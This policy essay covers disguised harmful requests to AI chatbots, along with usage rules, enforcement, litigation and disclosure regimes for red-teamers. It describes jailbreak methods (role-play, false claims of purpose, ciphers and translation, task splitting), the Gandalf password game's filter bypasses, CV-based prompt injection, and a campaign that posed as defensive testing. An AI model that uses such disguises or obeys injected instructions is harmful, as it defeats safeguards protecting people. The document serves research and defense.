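# Policy on Disguised Harmful Requests to AI Models: Usage Rules, Required Testing and Disclosure

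## What a disguised request is, and who can be asked to deal with it

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that develop them forbid certain uses, such as making weapons or writing malware, and train the models to refuse requests for them. A disguised request asks for forbidden help but is worded or arranged so that the model or its filters do not recognise it. A jailbreak is a technique, usually a disguise, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse, from training models to refuse to monitoring accounts.

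Jailbreaks are about as old as public chatbots. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes a block of text called "Do Anything Now" that circulated after ChatGPT launched and that users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. Providers have since made their models much harder to jailbreak. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement by the developer of Claude, says it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof, so someone has to deal with the jailbreaks that work.

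### A harmless example

In 2023 the security company Lakera put a game called Gandalf online, in which players try to get a language model to reveal a secret password. At the second level, the model is instructed never to reveal it. The model refuses a direct request but gives the password to a player who claims to be the administrator.

Lakera then added a filter that blocks any answer containing the password, so players asked for the word spelled letter by letter or in Pig Latin, which the filter didn't match. A later filter used a second language model to check each exchange for leaks. It caught the Pig Latin but checked only one request at a time, so players could ask for the first half of the word and then the second. The seventh level combined several filters, and players still got the password by asking for a German translation or an acrostic poem. By Lakera's count, only 8% of players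 made it that far.

The game shows the mechanism but little about current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that many leading models now resist most of the well-known methods, although people keep finding new ones. Models can still refuse a request and then answer it, even when the request is dangerous. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, recounts a covert exercise by the US Government Accountability Office in which four chatbots first refused and later gave investigators information that could be used to plan attacks.

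### The main kinds of disguise

In fiction or role-play, the user asks the model to write a story or play a character where the forbidden answer would fit. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families and counts role-play among the most common. In a false claim of purpose, the user gives an innocent reason for asking. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, saw attackers tell Gemini they were security researchers or students in a hacking competition. In encoding or translation, the user puts the request into a cipher or a language that is rare in the model's training data. In splitting, the user breaks a forbidden task into parts that each look innocent, sometimes across separate conversations. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that analysts at the security firm Cisco Talos found attackers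 had got past safeguards by splitting tasks and by claiming ownership.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces most hand-made jailbreaks to two weaknesses. First, models are trained both to follow users' instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and role-play brings these two goals into conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so a model may be able to read a cipher or a rare language in which it has had little training to refuse. Neither weakness fully explains splitting, where a user divides a harmful request into parts, because the provider may be willing to let the model answer each part.

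Attackers also combine disguises. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, the operators broke their attacks into small tasks that looked innocent. They also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, and prompt injection

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, as "Do Anything Now" did, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. Breadth matters because doing real harm often takes several steps, and, as Anthropic argues, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

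Sources use the term "universal" differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common way to report problems with AI systems, calls flaws "universal" when they affect many companies' systems at once. NIST calls that property transferability, as distinct from universality, and a jailbreak can have either one without the other.

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model reads the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, and may obey the candidate. The user is the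 recruiter, an innocent victim, so a rule against dishonest users would not cover the candidate. Many writers blur jailbreaking and prompt injection. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a jailbreak built on a false persona as a simple form of prompt injection.

### Why disguise is hard to exclude

Engineers build a safeguard by training a model or a filter on many examples of requests to allow and requests to refuse, rather than by giving it a list of forbidden sentences. Training produces a boundary that approximates the difference between the two kinds of request. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but, as CNAS points out, no model generalises perfectly from its examples, and attackers can look for the places where it goes wrong. Developers look for them too, and train the model on the failures they find. The *International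 AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

Two theoretical papers suggest that more examples would not be enough. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of everything a model writes, because the model can follow a user's instructions to put its answer in another form. The Pig Latin in the password game is a small example. The paper also describes "mosaic prompting", in which a user assembles a forbidden answer from permitted ones, so a filter doesn't help even if it judges each answer correctly.

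*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) contains a theorem about filters that check prompts before a model answers them. Take a language model that needs time *t* to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The proof constructs a second, somewhat slower model and a fast method of generating disguised prompts for it. These prompts draw almost exactly the same answers from the second model as the plain harmful prompts draw from the original. No filter whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can reject them. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that very fast filters will work, and providers have reason to want filters that use little computing time. It does not establish that any commercial model has such prompts, because it concerns a model made for the proof, and it does not rule out filters that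 take nearly as long to run as the model.

A second difficulty, separate from wording, is that many tasks are useful to both honest and dishonest people. Specialists call these tasks dual use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the standard example in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which is that finding a weakness in software helps an attacker exploit it and a defender repair it.

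Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories: prohibited, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use; low-risk dual use; and benign, such as debugging. The category depends partly on uplift, meaning how far the model's help takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A weakness counts as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and as high-risk if they cannot easily do so.

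For the high-risk category, which includes breaking into systems to test their defences, Anthropic holds that the difference between legitimate and harmful work is who does it and under what authorisation. Users can only claim these things in the text of a request, so a classifier could interpret the text correctly and still be unable to tell a professional tester from someone falsely claiming to be one.

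### Layers of safeguards and the safety margin

No single safeguard is reliable, so providers use several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, and they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Providers also review usage records for signs of abuse, close accounts, and limit who may use the most capable models. A disguise that gets past one layer may fail at the next, although NIST warns that a detection system can miss the same things as the model it monitors.

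Much of this depends on the provider running the model on its own servers. If the provider publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone can run a copy without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing.

Providers can also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the classifier misses fewer harmful ones. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may obtain only something that was probably harmless anyway. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. After outside researchers reported a way around it, the company added a classifier that stops the technique but also blocks more ordinary coding work.

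Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, who collected 279,000 attacks from the password game, put this trade-off into a formula:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

V is the value of a defence to the developer. Q is security, measured by the share of attackers who never succeed, and R is usefulness, measured for instance by the share of honest users' sessions that run without a block. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. It can't be determined by experiment, because it depends on how much inconvenience to honest people one thinks is worth accepting to prevent a misuse. Blocking every request gives the highest possible Q but an R of zero. The group also found that safeguards written into a model's instructions can make its answers worse without causing any refusals, so counting refusals understates what honest users lose.

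### The parties and five views of responsibility

Only the user knows what a request is really for. The provider is the company that develops a model and offers it to others, and its usage rules are the terms and policies on what people may do with its models. Users agree to these rules and can choose whether to follow them. The provider can change the training, the classifiers and the margin for everyone at once, and can block users it catches breaking the rules.

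Many people reach a model through a deployer, an organisation that builds it into its own product or work. A deployer may have little say over how the provider trained the model, but it can keep logs, check who its users are and confine the model to a narrow task, which Pfister and colleagues found generally improves security. As a paying customer, it can also ask the provider for evidence.

Outside researchers carry out adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which they try to make a model or its safeguards fail to find weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues argue that providers and deployers cannot find all the critical flaws themselves, especially when people use a system in settings its developers never considered. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed.

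A provider can encourage this work with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It can also offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. It can restrict what researchers publish through a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected companies first and publish after the weakness is fixed or after an agreed waiting period, called an embargo.

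Regulators and other public bodies can demand tests, run their own and restrict a model's release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models in the US, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does so in Britain. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July.

Opinion on where the main responsibility lies falls into five views:

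- The person who disguises a request has broken the rules, and providers should act against that user.
- A disguise that works is a flaw in a product, which whoever finds it should be able to report and the provider should repair.
- Providers will not test enough unless the law requires them to.
- Customers should demand evidence of testing in their contracts, since they can refuse to buy.
- Some failures are dangerous enough that a government should be able to stop a release.

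Many people hold several of these views at once. In its announcement of Fable 5's return, Anthropic invited researchers to submit jailbreaks, offered the government early access to future models for testing, and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. CNAS wants government agencies to receive reports of jailbreaks and respond to the worst ones, if necessary by cutting off public access. The views can also conflict, for example when a researcher has to break the usage rules to find a flaw.

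## The case for acting against the user: usage rules, bans and verified access

People usually disguise a request because they expect the model to refuse the plain version. Those who hold users mainly responsible therefore treat the disguise as evidence of intent. The user agreed to a set of rules, knew or suspected that the request broke them, and hid it. In their view, the user is still responsible for that choice, even if a weak filter made it easier.

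Providers can also draw on more information than their filters use. Someone who splits up a forbidden task may get an answer to every part, but the provider has a record of the whole series. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how the company deals with users who may be planning violence, says that one message may look harmless while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several conversations, suggests something worse. Investigators can also link accounts that belong to the same person.

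Bans also burden honest people less than a wider safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests from everyone. Closing an account affects only its owner, so by the formula in the password-game study, a ban can raise security without lowering usefulness if the company picks the right accounts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

A provider must state a rule before it can fairly punish anyone for breaking it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both forbid bypassing safeguards, but they differ in wording and scope. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a version that took effect on 15 September 2025, and the company has since revised it.

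| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No "circumventing our safeguards" and no "unsolicited safety testing" | No intentional bypassing of guardrails, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection" |
| In force | From 20 November 2026 | Current text, later than the September 2025 version |
| Who must comply | Everyone who uses OpenAI's services | Everyone who submits inputs, including users of other companies' products built on Claude |
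| Research | Only by exception, which OpenAI may grant to specific partners | Only with Anthropic's prior authorisation |
| Penalties | Loss of access or "other penalties", with a right to appeal | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination |

Neither policy has a general exemption for research. As written, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing applies even if the tester fails to get past any safeguard. The same policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" but does not distinguish evaluation from safety testing. Anthropic permits security research on computer systems that the tester owns or has the owner's permission to test. Anthropic owns Claude, so anyone who wants to test Claude itself also needs permission first.

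Anthropic's clause applies only to people who act intentionally, and the company adds that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This protects a novelist or a nurse whose ordinary question triggers a filter. OpenAI's clause has no such qualification, although the word "circumventing" suggests some intent.

Anthropic's policy also forbids users from spreading malicious activity over several accounts to avoid detection, returning after a ban with a new or borrowed account, or reselling access without permission. They may not use Claude to get around the guardrails of other platforms either, which seems to cover writing jailbreaks for a competitor's model.

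Contracts for particular products repeat the basic rule. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026 for school and university teachers, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI may suspend anyone who breaches the terms or whose use could cause risk or harm to others. The second ground matters for disguised requests because it does not require OpenAI to prove what the user intended.

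### From detection to a court order

Enforcement begins with automated monitoring. OpenAI uses classifiers, lists of blocked terms, models that reason about a conversation, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because software may detect a warning sign without capturing what the user meant. The reviewers then dismiss the case, send it for closer examination or find a violation.

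Anthropic's policy allows penalties as mild as a warning or throttling, which slows the account down. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. It has a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to assist violence. Users can appeal, and OpenAI reviews appeals to confirm the outcome.

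In a small number of cases, OpenAI reports users to the police because their conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company can report a user who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. Both providers also report child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

A provider can also go to court. OpenAI's terms for teachers send most disputes to private arbitration, but they let either side ask a judge for an order to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of entering its Azure OpenAI service with stolen customer credentials, bypassing its safety measures and selling the access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used. In February 2025 the company named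 four defendants, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Such a lawsuit can reach sellers, who do more damage than a single user because all their customers benefit from the technique, but collecting a judgment from defendants in four jurisdictions is harder.

Third parties have also begun to ask courts for bans. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued the company, alleging that he used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order prevented the company from restoring it before the hearing.

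### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on enforcement. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of them and the company's investigators found others. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

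Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 574 of them, or 69%, used it to develop attack tools, usually malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up signals about the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They added the signals rather than multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a substantial score. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts in the study.

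Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score is based partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so improving them could also affect the score.

The study covers only the accounts Anthropic banned that had enough detail to match against the catalogue, so its percentages describe well-documented cases. It also cannot give a catch rate, because it leaves out people whose disguises got past both the filters and the investigators.

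It does support the argument about patterns. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human involvement. An investigator with the whole record could notice this, but a filter that judges requests one at a time would have trouble doing so.

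But investigators may find misuse only after it has done harm. The same operators broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries while using Claude. A ban ends such a campaign but doesn't undo the break-ins. Anthropic has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block some prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as users make them. It also used the findings from the banned accounts to update its classifiers, so enforcement against users can improve the product for everyone else.

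### Fewer restrictions for verified professionals

Blocking requests creates a problem for people whose job is to attack systems with permission, because a classifier may be unable to tell them from impostors. With verified access, the provider vets the person before the conversation and then relaxes some safeguards for that account.

Users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security work or its Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Each programme has its own eligibility criteria. For security work, the usage policy requires people to comply with the law and to own or operate the system they are testing, have the owner's authorisation, or stay within an authorised bug bounty or a published policy on reporting weaknesses. A professional can document that they meet these conditions. Since the study of banned accounts, Anthropic has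 been sending the riskier dual-use work through the cyber programme.

OpenAI's arrangement is more individual. Under its usage policies, it may grant a specific partner an exception for a use that benefits society, after considering who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards apply and what it promises about compliance. The exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A security company with permission to test one kind of system, for example, could not rely on that permission for other work.

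OpenAI may confirm that someone is a teacher by asking them to validate a school email address or send information to an outside identity-checking company, and it forbids them to share the account. Similar evidence could show that an applicant works for a security firm, but not what they intend to do with their access. An outsider might also exploit a legitimate customer's access, as in Microsoft's allegations about stolen credentials.

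Verification strengthens the case for acting against users because it makes bans more effective. Someone with an anonymous account loses little when the provider closes it. A professional who has proved their identity can't easily return as a different person, and may have to answer to an employer. But verification disadvantages honest people who lack the right documents, such as a student or an independent researcher with no client to confirm that the work is authorised.

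### Raine v. OpenAI

If users are responsible for getting round safeguards, a provider might use that as a defence when someone comes to harm. OpenAI has used this defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

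In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

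According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the teenager repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, for instance by presenting his questions as work on a fictional character. The company said this broke its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass protective measures, as Storyboard18 reported, citing TechCrunch. In the filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

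The parents accept in their lawsuit that their son got round safeguards, but they disagree with OpenAI about what follows from that. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, accused the company of trying to shift the blame. The family says OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model their son used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

The plaintiffs' most damaging allegation is that OpenAI's system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm content, but no safety mechanism activated. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint, the system flagged 377 messages, some with more than 90% confidence. If the plaintiffs prove this, the case will count against the idea that a provider's wider view of its users makes up for the failures of its filters, because OpenAI would have had evidence of the pattern and done nothing.

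The defence's claim that the use was unforeseeable is also weak, because a rule against bypassing safeguards is some evidence that the company expected people to try. The idea that disguise reveals a guilty mind fits this case badly too, since it was made for criminals who want help to harm others and know they shouldn't have it. A teenager in distress who says that his question is for a story may be hiding his purpose, but he is also the person the safeguard exists to protect.

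The procedural rulings of 2026 did not require any judge to settle these questions. In February a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. By August the suits had a judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October an advocacy group and its partners filed four more suits, and the group expects them to join the same proceeding.

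### The suits by state governments

OpenAI made a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That may be right, since a conversation that looks sinister after a crime may have been ambiguous before it. But the more often conversations are ambiguous in this way, the less a provider can promise to catch dangerous users by watching for patterns.

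State governments have sued OpenAI rather than its users. Florida sued in June 2026, in a complaint that treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers, so large passages of the complaints are identical.

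The main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not, especially for children. The complaints allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. In *Raine*, OpenAI treats circumvention as the user's breach of contract, while the states cite how easy it is as evidence that the company misled the public. Both could be correct, because a user can break a rule even if the company exaggerates how well its product enforces it.

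The states are seeking civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates and strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate measures. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous.

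### People who don't fear a ban

Usage rules deter only people who have something to lose. A student or an employee may value an account enough to stop after a warning. A criminal can open another one, borrow one or pay with a stolen card, and Anthropic's policy has a clause against each of these, which suggests they are familiar problems. A spy agency may treat losing an account as routine. Someone running a model from published weights has no account to lose, and the developer may never find out how they used it.

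Supporters can answer that bans don't have to stop everyone to be useful. Each ban delays the attacker, and the records help the provider recognise the next attempt. This argument is good for fraud or routine malware, where an attacker needs continuing access and the harm builds up gradually. It is weaker where a single successful response could contribute to a catastrophe, because the attacker may need the model only once and the penalty comes after the event.

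Enforcement also requires surveillance, because to find disguised requests a provider has to monitor many conversations and have staff read some of them, including private ones that turn out to be innocent. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and places them under confidentiality rules. Reviewing less would protect users' privacy, but the provider would miss more disguised requests. The *Raine* complaint shows that a court may also later hear about warnings a company collected and didn't act on.

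### Honest testers under the same rules

The rules also restrict people who are trying to help. To test whether a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to attempt what the rules forbid, and the attempt may look just like an attack in the provider's records. OpenAI's policy prohibits unsolicited testing, whatever the tester finds, and Anthropic's requires permission first. Researchers who obey the rules may therefore leave a weakness undiscovered while attackers keep looking for it.

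Asking for permission gives the company a say in who examines its product and, if it attaches conditions, in what they may examine. A researcher who expects to embarrass the company has reason to doubt it will agree, but going ahead anyway risks losing an account they may need for the rest of their work.

Providers have a reasonable argument for keeping the rule. If research were a complete excuse, anyone caught using a jailbreak could claim to be a researcher, as hackers already do when talking to models. Providers would again have to judge intentions from text, which disguised requests are designed to make unreliable. A safe harbor could avoid this by basing protection on conduct instead. It would cover testers who stayed within published limits, left other people's data alone and reported what they found.

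## The case for treating a successful disguise as a product flaw to be reported

Many researchers think a disguise that works shows a flaw in the product, whoever typed it and for whatever reason. Banning one user leaves the flaw open to everyone else, so the provider needs to hear about it and repair it. Software companies faced a similar problem long before chatbots existed. Outsiders kept finding weaknesses in their products, and the companies couldn't always tell helpful outsiders from attackers. The industry gradually settled on rules for reporting, which these researchers want AI companies to adopt.

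### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web browser lets a malicious page read saved passwords. Under coordinated disclosure, she sends the browser's maker a private report explaining how to reproduce the problem. The company confirms the problem and decides how urgent it is, a step called triage. She keeps the details confidential during an embargo, often of 90 days, while the company writes and distributes a fix. The company then publishes an advisory telling customers which versions have the flaw and how to update them.

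The company gets time to repair the browser before attackers learn the details, and the researcher may publish after a set date, so the company can't keep her finding secret by doing nothing.

When a flaw affects many companies, or a company doesn't answer, a researcher can go to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department's research agency had it set up in 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that spread by copying itself, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. CERT/CC began as an emergency contact point and later took on coordinating disclosure as well. Its staff take in reports, work out which companies need to know, help them agree on a disclosure date and publish the result.

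Many companies now invite reports. Some publish a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets out the rules but pays nothing, and others run a bug bounty, which pays for reports. HackerOne and Bugcrowd host both kinds of programme for their customers. People who report bugs still run into many problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) summarises earlier research in which they complained of slow replies, arguments over severity and little feedback.

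### The proposal for AI

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a similar system in AI. Its main elements are a standard report, company programmes that protect researchers, and a central body that passes reports on.

A standard report would state which system the researcher tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the report would also include how often the bad answer appears. Ordinary software usually responds to the same input in the same way, but a language model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. A company that tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal might wrongly close the case.

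The company programmes would accept reports of safety problems as well as security problems, while many bug bounties cover only security. They would also let people report anonymously and stay in touch while the company works on a fix, which is difficult if the company offers only an email address.

The case for a central body is that flaws often transfer between models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model has a good chance of working on similar models from other companies, but a bug bounty normally informs only the company that runs it. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers tell only one developer, or nobody. Their proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might need to act, such as model developers, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws, because an unrepaired jailbreak is more likely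 to leak as more companies learn of it.

### What testers risk in the United States

A usage policy forms part of a company's terms of service, so a researcher who breaks it also breaks a contract. The company may then close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had what the resulting article called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning or explanation.

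The group also describes colleagues who chose milder tests than they thought useful, or shared their findings only with close contacts, because they were unsure how companies would react. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is limited. It comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up.

A more serious threat is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers not to charge good-faith security research. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. According to Jones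 Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department will also decline most cases where someone only exceeded what a contract allowed. These commitments make it unlikely that federal prosecutors would charge someone just for jailbreaking a chatbot.

But the policy applies only to prosecutors. As JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out, it has no effect on civil claims, so a company can still sue. It also covers only security research. A tester who gets a model to write racist job advertisements has found a real problem, but perhaps not a security flaw. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the department's wording reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

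### The copyright ruling of October 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Computer programs can be copyrighted works, and researchers feared that a court might treat a chatbot's guardrails as such a measure and jailbreaking as circumvention.

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. Jonathan Weiss asked for one to cover research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked the office to extend it to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

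The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted its recommendation in full, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The main reason was that jailbreaking probably doesn't violate section 1201, which makes the refusal less of a setback for researchers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

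The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that, under the statute, a measure controls access if people have to apply information, a process or a treatment to get in. A login page qualifies because it requires a password, but a guardrail has no such requirement, since a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get through the filters and produce an answer. Even if a guardrail did control access, a jailbreak prompt would probably not circumvent it in the legal sense. The prompt may defeat the guardrail's purpose, but the Office found no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other prompt.

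The office reached similar conclusions about two other things testers do. Opening a new account after a ban may break the company's terms, but most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention. Limits on how many requests a user can send do not control access, because they only require the user to wait.

It also doubted that section 1201 was what deterred researchers. Companies can suspend accounts regardless of copyright law, and the academics had written that this risk alone might deter people. The petitioners could not name a project abandoned because of section 1201. In one study they cited, the testers cut back their work on Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, because repeated attempts led to suspension. The same team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

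The office was entitled to ask for examples, but the lack of them doesn't prove much, because researchers rarely publish accounts of projects they decided not to start.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, supported an exemption. It agreed that most of the methods fell outside section 1201, except jailbreaks that extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behaviour. It considered these circumvention if the developer had trained the model to keep the instructions secret, but the Copyright Office disagreed.

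The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, written from the petitioners' side, argues that a researcher threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 may now be able to call the threat baseless. But the Copyright Office gave an interpretation, which is weaker than an exemption. Someone who breaks encryption to study bias may still be liable, and its interpretation does not affect the CFAA or contracts.

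### What a safe harbor can promise

Companies could remove much of the remaining risk themselves. In their paper on safe harbors, Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers for two promises. In a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of use that forbid the testing. In a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend the researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Researchers need the technical promise too, because a company can stop their work by suspending their accounts, without going to court.

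Protection would depend on testers' conduct, including whether they keep the details confidential for an agreed period. A criminal who used a jailbreak for fraud would not qualify, so the company could still act against them. The paper also argues that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

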